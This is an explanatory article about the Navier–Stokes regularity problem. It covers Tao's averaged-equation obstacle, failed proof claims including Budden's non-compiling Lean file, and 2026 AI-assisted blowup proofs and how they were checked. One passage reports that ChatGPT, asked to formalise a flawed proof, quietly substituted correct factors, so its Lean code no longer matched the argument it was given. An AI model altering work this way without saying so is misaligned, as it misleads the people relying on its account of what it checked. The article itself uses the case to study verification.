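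This matters because energy is almost the only thing mathematicians know how to control. With the viscosity set to 1, a smooth flow with no outside force obeys

½ ∫ |u(x, T)|² dx + ∫₀ᵀ ∫ |∇u|² dx dt = ½ ∫ |u₀(x)|² dx.

The first term is the energy left at time T, the second is the energy that friction has removed, and the right side is the energy at the start. So the energy can never exceed its starting value.

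Suppose a flow starts with 1 unit of energy, and we want to show that the energy can't all gather in a whirlpool a millimetre wide. That whirlpool would have a thousand times the energy of the small one in the table, so enlarging it to a metre by the same rule would give a flow with 1,000 units. If the whirlpool were a thousandth of a millimetre wide, the enlarged flow would have a million units. The energy law therefore permits ever more violent behavior at smaller scales, which is where a breakdown would happen. Mathematicians call a quantity with this weakness supercritical.

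In two dimensions the volume factor is λ⁻² instead of λ⁻³, so rescaling leaves the energy unchanged and the bound is equally strong at every scale. Mathematicians solved the two-dimensional problem long ago, which is consistent with this.

In three dimensions, ∫ |u|³ dx is unchanged by rescaling, which makes it a critical quantity. Mathematicians know that a flow stays smooth as long as this integral stays bounded, but they had no way to derive that bound from the energy law. In *Mild criticality breaking for the Navier-Stokes equations*, Barker and Prange (2020) proved global regularity under a slightly weaker assumption, that certain slightly supercritical quantities stay bounded. This was real progress, but it was small, and the weaker bound was also unproved.

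### Tao's averaged equation

Because of this scaling, experts had long thought that the energy law and standard estimates could not prove global regularity, though some people kept trying. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out to make the obstacle rigorous. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) built an equation that closely resembles Navier–Stokes and proved that its solutions can blow up in finite time.

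He began by writing the real equation, without an outside force, as

∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u).

Here Δu is friction, and B(u, u) combines the transport term with the pressure. Tao kept the friction but replaced B with B̃, an average of B applied to many rotated, resized and filtered copies of the flow. He chose the weights in this average to keep the interactions he wanted and suppress those that might interfere.

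The new equation obeys the energy law exactly, because B̃, like B, moves energy around without creating or destroying any. The usual upper bounds on the size of B also hold for B̃, possibly with different constants. Yet Tao found a smooth starting flow for which the new equation has no smooth solution that lasts forever.

In his construction, most of the energy moves into a small ball around one point, then into a smaller ball, and so on. A rough calculation shows why friction can't stop it. Suppose the energy and viscosity are both 1, and the energy is in a ball of radius r. The fluid's speed is then about r^(−3/2), so it crosses the ball in a time of about r^(5/2). Friction takes a time of about r² to slow it down. If r = 0.0001, the fluid crosses the ball in 10⁻¹⁰, while friction takes 10⁻⁸, a hundred times longer. If the radius halves at each step, each step takes less than a fifth as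 long as the one before. Infinitely many steps together then take only about 1.2 times as long as the first, so the breakdown happens in a finite time.

Keeping the energy together was the hard part. In an earlier simplified model by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović, energy started to leave each scale before it had all arrived, so it spread over many scales and friction removed it. Tao used four linked quantities at each scale, arranged like the parts of an electrical circuit, to hold the energy back briefly and then pass it on abruptly.

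If a proof of global regularity uses only the energy law and the standard bounds on B, the same steps would prove that Tao's equation never breaks down, which is false. A correct proof must therefore use some property of the real transport term that the averaged one lacks. Tao acknowledged that such arguments exist. For example, one known method needs to control the nonlinear term at each point, and he could not see whether it would work for his equation.

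Tao's result does not prevent a proof of breakdown. In a blog post about the paper, Tao wrote that he was increasingly inclined to believe that the real equations do break down, though only for a very small set of starting flows. He suggested adapting his construction to the real equations. According to Scientific American's *A Fluid New Path in Grand Math Challenge*, a reprint of a Quanta article from 2014, he did not expect this to succeed within five years, and Charles Fefferman called it "a tall order".

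### No stated idea

Susan Friedlander, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, told the same magazine that everyone in the field would agree the existing tools were not enough to prove global regularity. She expected that proving or disproving it would need something nonstandard.

A credible claimant should therefore be able to name the new tool. Someone claiming global regularity should say which property of the transport term gets the proof past Tao's obstacle, and someone claiming breakdown should describe a flow that breaks down and explain why friction doesn't stop it. Nobody in Freeman's thread reported that Budden had done either.

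By contrast, *Global regularity for the Navier-Stokes equations with application to global solvability* (Ri, 2026), a claimed proof posted the same January, describes its method in the abstract. Ri, who works at North Korea's State Academy of Sciences, introduces a measure of a flow's size that is slightly weaker than a critical one, then uses it to estimate the fine detail of the flow. The method could still be wrong, but a specialist can immediately see which estimate to check and ask whether it would also hold for Tao's equation.

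The forum's critics didn't make this argument explicitly. Olšák reported a common belief that Budden was nowhere near a solution, and Tomas Skrivan compared him to anyone who lazily asks a language model to solve an open problem. Neither discussed what a solution would need. The lack of an idea is also weaker evidence than a false step would have been, because Budden could have been keeping his method private until his self-imposed deadline.

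### Earlier claims

Scientific American reported in 2014 that purported proofs of global regularity appeared every few months, and that all of them so far had contained a fatal flaw. Some came from experienced mathematicians.

On 28 September 2006 Penny Smith, a mathematician at Lehigh University who had worked on related equations for 30 years, posted *Immortal Smooth Solution of the Three Space Dimensional Navier-Stokes System* (Smith, 2006), which claimed a smooth solution that lasts forever. Many mathematicians were reading it when, eight days later, she replaced the abstract with a notice that she was withdrawing the paper because of "a serious flaw". In the comments on *Navier-Stokes Equation Progress?*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, Smith traced the error to an unpublished theorem from her earlier work. Her proof needed the theorem to compare solutions over an infinite time, but she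 found that the comparison held only for a limited time, which depended on the functions involved.

Deane Yang, a geometer who had worked with Smith, wrote in the same comments that when he had a new theorem, he spent about 90% of his time checking it. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone could solve Navier–Stokes, write up the solution and check it properly in less than a year. Smith replied that she had spent about ten years on the underlying papers and a month on Navier–Stokes itself, mostly checking. Yang's comment is relevant to Budden, who spoke of writing all his code at the last minute.

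In early 2014 mathematicians were examining a long paper in Russian by Mukhtarbay Otelbaev of the Eurasian National University in Kazakhstan. The Aperiodical's *So what happened to the abc conjecture and Navier-Stokes?* describes him as an eminent mathematician whose work people took seriously. His main theorem was about a class of abstract equations that shared some properties with Navier–Stokes. According to the theorem, a solution that satisfies a weak bound must also satisfy a much stronger one.

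The University of Warwick's *3D Navier-Stokes equations* records how Otelbaev's theorem failed. A user called "sup" posted a counterexample on a Russian forum, an equation that met all of Otelbaev's conditions but violated his conclusion. Stephen Montgomery-Smith tidied it up and posted it on a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Tao then found a simpler version that also dealt with Otelbaev's proposed repair. Readers traced the mistake to page 56, where an extra factor appeared from one inequality to the next. Otelbaev wrote to Montgomery-Smith that "to my shame" the inequality was incorrect and a proposition that relied on it was unproved.

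Smith and Otelbaev both published enough for others to find a specific false step, and both then admitted the error, but Budden never published that much.

A closer comparison is the claimed Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture that Sweeney brought to the forum in July 2025. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The forum's review took 12 minutes. The file did not exclude zero, which stays at zero forever, and its first numerical step required 2 to be less than or equal to 3/2. After forum members fixed the list of libraries it imported, Lean reported 32 errors, and Michael Rothgang concluded that nobody had ever built the file.

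Ruben Van de Velde saw one benefit in such claims. People used to post impenetrable documents that someone had to read to find the nonsense, but now critics only had to point out that the code didn't compile.

Past failures are a reason to start with a low estimate of a new claim's chances and then look at the work, but they can't prove that the claim will fail. Physics Today's *Navier–Stokes equations remain elusive* (2014) notes that Grigory Perelman had solved the Poincaré conjecture, then the only Millennium problem to have been solved. Anyone who had dismissed his papers because earlier proofs had failed would have been wrong.

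### The DeepMind connection

Budden's former employer, DeepMind, was a reason to start with a higher estimate of his chances. The company's interest in the problem had been public since June 2025, when Nguyễn (2025), in *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, shared a newspaper report on the Lean forum about its collaboration with the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano to solve Navier–Stokes. In mid-December, 17 traders on the play-money market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* put the chance that this team would publish a solution by 2027 at 22%. If Budden had been part of the team, his announcement would have deserved much more attention.

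Wieser pointed out that he hadn't co-written the company's September paper, *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025). A singularity is a point where a quantity such as the velocity's rate of change becomes infinite. A stable singularity still forms if the starting flow changes slightly, whereas the smallest disturbance can prevent an unstable one. Mathematicians suspected that any singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations without boundaries would be unstable, and unstable ones are very hard to find by ordinary simulation.

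The researchers searched for unstable singularities with small neural networks, which they trained to reduce the error in candidate solutions to the equations. They found new families in three systems, which Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* lists as the Euler equations for a fluid with a boundary, an equation for flow through porous materials such as soil, and the Boussinesq equations used for the atmosphere. Only the hardware's rounding errors limited the accuracy of some solutions, making them precise enough to be the starting point for a computer-assisted proof.

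None of this solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, which might prevent a breakdown, and a boundary can help a singularity form. The paper presents its work on systems with boundaries as an intermediate step. Pedram Hassanzadeh, a fluid dynamicist at the University of Chicago who was not involved, thought finding a singularity in the Euler equations was a big achievement but left the main question about Navier–Stokes open.

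The paper would have given Budden's claim little support even if he had helped to write it. It used networks with only thousands to tens of thousands of parameters to find numerical solutions, while Budden was using language models to write Lean. Its aim was also to find breakdown, whereas Budden was probably claiming global regularity. Buzzard recalled that the extra credence from DeepMind "all fell apart within a few hours".

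### What the traders thought

The only published odds on Budden's claim come from *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*. On 24 December 2025, a week before his deadline, the market had 18 traders and these prices:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| No proof, or code that doesn't compile | 35% |
| Incomplete proof, for example one with "sorry" or an added axiom | 31% |
| Wrong problem, or an error in the formal statement | 24% |
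| Mathematical error or another kind of failure | 6% |
| A bug in Lean | 3% |
| Validated as correct | 2% |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Traders disagreed about how the claim would fail, but hardly anyone expected it to succeed. They thought a bug in Lean was slightly more likely than a correct proof.

They were less pessimistic about the Millennium problems in general. In April 2025, a prediction market with 100 traders on whether at least one of the remaining problems would be solved before 2030 stood at 47%.

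The 2% is still poor evidence of Budden's exact chances. Only eighteen people bet, using play money, and some were probably relying on the same posts on X. Prices this low are also imprecise, because a trader who was certain that Budden would fail had to stake 98 units to win 2 and so had little reason to correct the price. The figure may therefore mean little more than "very unlikely". None of the categories covered useful partial progress either, such as a new estimate that fell short of a full proof.

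The market was due to close on 1 February 2026, and there is no known record of its result. If Budden published no complete, compilable proof by the end of January, the rules favored resolving it to the first category. But the creator had promised to judge Budden's best version, which could have led to "incomplete" instead.

### How much should a broken file matter?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these reasons combine. Suppose 100,000 people each announce a Navier–Stokes proof in circumstances like Budden's, and 100 of them have one. Before seeing any work, we would give each person a 0.1% chance of being right.

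Now suppose that 10% of the people with a proof would first release a Lean file that doesn't compile, compared with 60% of the others. That gives 10 people with a proof and 59,940 without. The chance that someone who releases such a file has a proof is 10 in 59,950, or about 1 in 6,000.

The result depends mostly on the starting estimate. If half of the people with a proof would release a broken file, perhaps because they were new to Lean, the chance would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200. Under the original assumptions, someone who started at 2% would still end up at about 1 in 300. Buzzard's reaction on the first day makes most sense given that the claim started out very unlikely and needed strong evidence, while the evidence Budden offered made it less likely.

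Good evidence could have reversed this quickly. Suppose that after the broken file, a claimant publishes either a written proof that survives a first careful reading by specialists, or a complete Lean proof of a statement that experts have already approved. The table follows the same imaginary group, and each of the last two rows starts from the people who released a broken file:

| Evidence | People with a proof | People without | Chance of a real proof |
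|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Broken Lean file | 10 | 59,940 | 0.02% |
| Then a written proof that survives a first reading | 8 | 60 | 12% |
| Then a complete Lean proof that passes every check | 9 | 0.6 | 94% |

The third row assumes that 8 of the 10 people with a proof could produce such a document, and that one in 1,000 of the others could write something wrong that fooled specialists for a while. A 12% chance would be worth an expert's time, though the mistakes of Smith and Otelbaev show why it shouldn't be much higher at that stage. The last row assumes that 9 of the 10 succeed, and that one in 100,000 of the others passes the check because of a mistake in the statement or a bug in Lean. Running the proof through a second kernel would reduce that risk.

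Budden could also have made real progress seem more likely with something much smaller. A Lean proof of a known result, such as the short-time existence of a smooth solution, would have been evidence that he could handle the real equations. A page explaining which property of the transport term he was using, and why Tao's averaged equation lacks it, would have given specialists a specific claim to test.

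## Did the AI proof of September 2026 show the sceptics wrong?

On 8 September 2026, less than nine months after Budden released his first file, OpenAI published a complete Lean proof that settles the prize problem, along with a paper of about 165 pages. An AI system had found the proof. Anyone who doubted Budden because they thought AI was years away from solving a Millennium problem was wrong. But most of the critics on the Lean forum doubted him because he hadn't shown them a proof.

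### What OpenAI published

The proof establishes alternatives C and D, the two that allow an outside force. For every viscosity, it gives a smooth force that sets a fluid at rest in motion and makes its speed unbounded at time 1, while the fluid's energy stays below a fixed limit. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumors that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They used large groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups worked on A and B and others on C and D.

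The researchers also included some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents surprised them by proving, in about 50 hours, that an Euler flow can break down with no outside force. The researchers then reassigned agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

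With forcing allowed, we can make any incompressible flow satisfy the equations by working out the force it needs. But if the flow blows up, that force normally becomes infinite too, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI therefore needed a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. In the vortex at the center of this flow, fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and escapes up and down along it, so the core becomes thinner and spins faster. Whenever the time left before the breakdown falls by a factor of 10,000, the core's radius shrinks 100-fold and its speed rises slightly more than 100-fold. Its energy falls to little more than a hundredth of its earlier value, because the core contains so much less fluid. The integral ∫ |u|³ dx over the core, which would have to stay bounded to prevent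 a breakdown, grows by less than half in that time but never stops growing.

The hardest part is the ring where the vortex meets slower fluid outside. The forces there don't balance, and an outside force that balanced them would become infinite. The proof instead adds bursts of ripples to the ring. A tiny outside force starts each burst, and the difference in speed between neighboring layers of fluid amplifies it. The ripples then carry enough momentum to restore the balance before friction damps them out. Infinitely many bursts, on smaller and smaller scales, maintain the balance up to the moment of breakdown.

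### The mathematics behind it

Few mathematicians had tried to use the force in this way. Scientific American reported that most experts leave it out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow breaks down. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent several years developing an approach that uses the force, starting with Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral dissertation in 2021.

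Their method builds a breakdown in stages. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a much finer ripple, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially, as Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon. The ripple dominates the flow just before the breakdown, and the process repeats with a finer one. If N(u) is the force needed to produce a flow u, then adding a ripple w requires an extra force of N(u + w) − N(u). At each stage, w is large but the extra force is tiny. After infinitely many stages, the velocity is infinite at some point, but the total force is still finite.

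The difficulty is that a finite force can still be rough. Suppose the k-th stage adds a force of 2^(−k) sin(4^k x). These forces shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 1, but the slope of the k-th one reaches 2^k, which grows without limit. For the total to be smooth, the forces have to shrink faster than any power of their frequency grows. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force.

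Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used language models to make the force smooth. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations. Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster announced proofs for Euler and two simpler systems. That night Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that experts now widely expected a forced breakdown in Navier–Stokes, and that a proof looked feasible in the near future. OpenAI announced such a proof about 12 hours after Buckmaster's post.

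According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denied this but acknowledged that the pair's work on forced Euler came first. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled and that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

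### How outsiders checked the proof

OpenAI proved C and D as stated in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures. Tomas Skrivan had submitted that formalisation in January, after Budden's claim drew attention to the faulty one in LeanDojo. Anyone can repeat the check with Comparator.

A Lean check of the theorem doesn't certify the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The Lean version compiled because ChatGPT had used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead.

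They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code and found similar mismatches. One lemma in the paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is enough for the final result, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order, but it doesn't confirm the lemma as printed. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a different argument to get a different bound on the effect of the pressure. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they want referees to examine it like any other paper.

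The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute requires a two-year wait, so it can't award the prize before late 2028. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Some of the disappointment was about the force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett wrote that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI answered a question the Clay Institute had asked, even if many mathematicians cared more about the other one. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026) that they weren't learning much from the solution. That is a fair complaint about the proof's value to mathematics, but the theorem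 is still true.

### Is the unforced problem still open?

Alternative A covers only fluids with no outside force, so a breakdown in a forced fluid can't refute it. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, and without the force it would stay at rest forever, which is a smooth solution.

In OpenAI's construction, the force that builds up the vortex has to keep acting right up to time 1, because each burst of ripples needs its own small push and infinitely many bursts are still to come at any earlier moment. If the force were switched off just before time 1 and the flow at that moment treated as a new starting flow, the remaining bursts would be missing. The balance around the core would then fail, and the vortex might die away.

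On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that flows can break down without a force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows a route experts had expected. That route is to compute an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work before it was a properly written proof.

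The proof covers both infinite space and the periodic case, so it would make A and B false. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported on 21 November that the code assumes that a particular numerical profile exists, and that the pair had not yet released the data for it. They had published only a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that will let readers confirm that nobody changed the file before its release. A separate computer check of the numbers was also unpublished.

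In the version released in November, Lean had checked only that an unforced flow can break down if the profile exists. Budden's early files also rested on unproved assumptions, and it would be inconsistent to reject those but ignore the assumption that the profile exists. But Alpöge and Buckmaster stated what they assumed, promised to release the data, and published the rest of the argument. A computer can settle whether their numbers work, whereas nobody knew how to prove the kind of bound that a global regularity proof needs.

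C and D are therefore settled. A and B are very probably false, but outsiders need the missing data to confirm it for themselves.

### How OpenAI's release compares with Budden's

| | Budden, December 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete code | Two public files, one of which compiled; neither proved the theorem | Full Lean proofs of C and D |
| Correct statement | LeanDojo's, which was false for reasons unrelated to fluids | The Formal Conjectures versions of C and D |
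| Readable argument | Some equations, but no written proof that anyone could point to | A full paper, with a physical description and an outline |
| Earlier mathematics | No method or earlier result that anyone on the forum reported | Known work on unstable vortices and oscillating flows, and an approach similar to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's |
| Independent checks | Readers found errors and no proof | Anyone can repeat the Lean check; outside mathematicians have compared the code with the paper |

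The most serious problem with Budden's claimed proof is that it lacks an argument. The broken statement is the least serious, because he could have replaced it with a better one.

OpenAI's paper also gives an incomplete account of earlier work. Its section on previous research starts in 1934 but doesn't name Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, although Quanta Magazine considered it clear that the proof drew on their ideas. Readers could still see what kind of construction the proof used and compare it with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

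The successful claims differed from Budden's in their supporting evidence, not their presentation. Buckmaster called one of his September papers "AI slop" and apologised for it, but mathematicians took the work seriously because it came with Lean proofs and extended a known method. He and Alpöge also believed they had a proof of breakdown for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, they held it back because Lean had not finished checking it. Budden announced his result before his code worked, and he was still trying to fix the code after his deadline.

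The two conclusions also differ. Budden probably claimed global regularity, and OpenAI's proof of breakdown under an external force doesn't settle whether that claim is true. If the November proof is correct, global regularity is false, so Budden can't have had a correct proof of it.

### Which of the January doubts held up?

The doubts that depended on the limits of AI have not held up well. Skrivan had compared Budden to anyone who lazily asks a language model to solve an open problem. If he meant that a language model couldn't solve a problem like this, he was proved wrong within eight months. Eric Wieser expected AI systems to prove the known results about Navier–Stokes long before they made progress on the open question, but an AI system solved the open question soon after he said this. Deane Yang's older view, that nobody could solve the problem, write up the solution and check it in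 less than a year, also looks out of date. OpenAI went from its first prompts to a Lean-checked proof in less than a week.

OpenAI's proof is good evidence of what AI could do in September 2026, but it doesn't mean Budden could have done the same alone with a much earlier model. He was using ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025, and OpenAI started training the model behind its proof the following August. OpenAI also had thousands of agents, millions of dollars' worth of computing, and researchers who decided which problems to pursue and which ideas to share.

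In January, Mirek Olšák answered Budden's complaints about Lean by saying that an AI system able to solve a Millennium problem should manage the Lean work too. His remark has held up well, since OpenAI's Lean work took about a fifth as long as finding the proof.

The expert arguments about why global regularity is so hard to prove also still hold, because OpenAI didn't prove global regularity. Tao's averaged equation still rules out any proof that uses only the energy law and standard estimates. His suspicion that solutions of the real equations can break down now looks right.

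Kevin Buzzard objected on the first day that the code didn't compile. That objection had nothing to do with what AI could do, and OpenAI's proof doesn't fix the code or supply the argument it lacked. The proof also doesn't affect Jason Rute's judgement that the later file was nowhere near complete.

The September proof should change the verdict very little, as the earlier example of 100,000 imaginary claimants illustrates. Under the invented numbers in that example, someone with a broken Lean file had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of having a proof. If the critics had badly underestimated AI, and the starting chance should have been 1% instead of 0.1%, the chance after a broken file would still be only about 1 in 600, with the other assumptions unchanged.

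For a claim made today, the starting chance should be higher, but a broken file should also count more heavily against it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* points out that AI can now write Lean for people, so someone with a real proof has much less excuse for code that doesn't compile. If only 1% of people with a proof would release a broken file, instead of 10%, the chance falls back to about 1 in 6,000.
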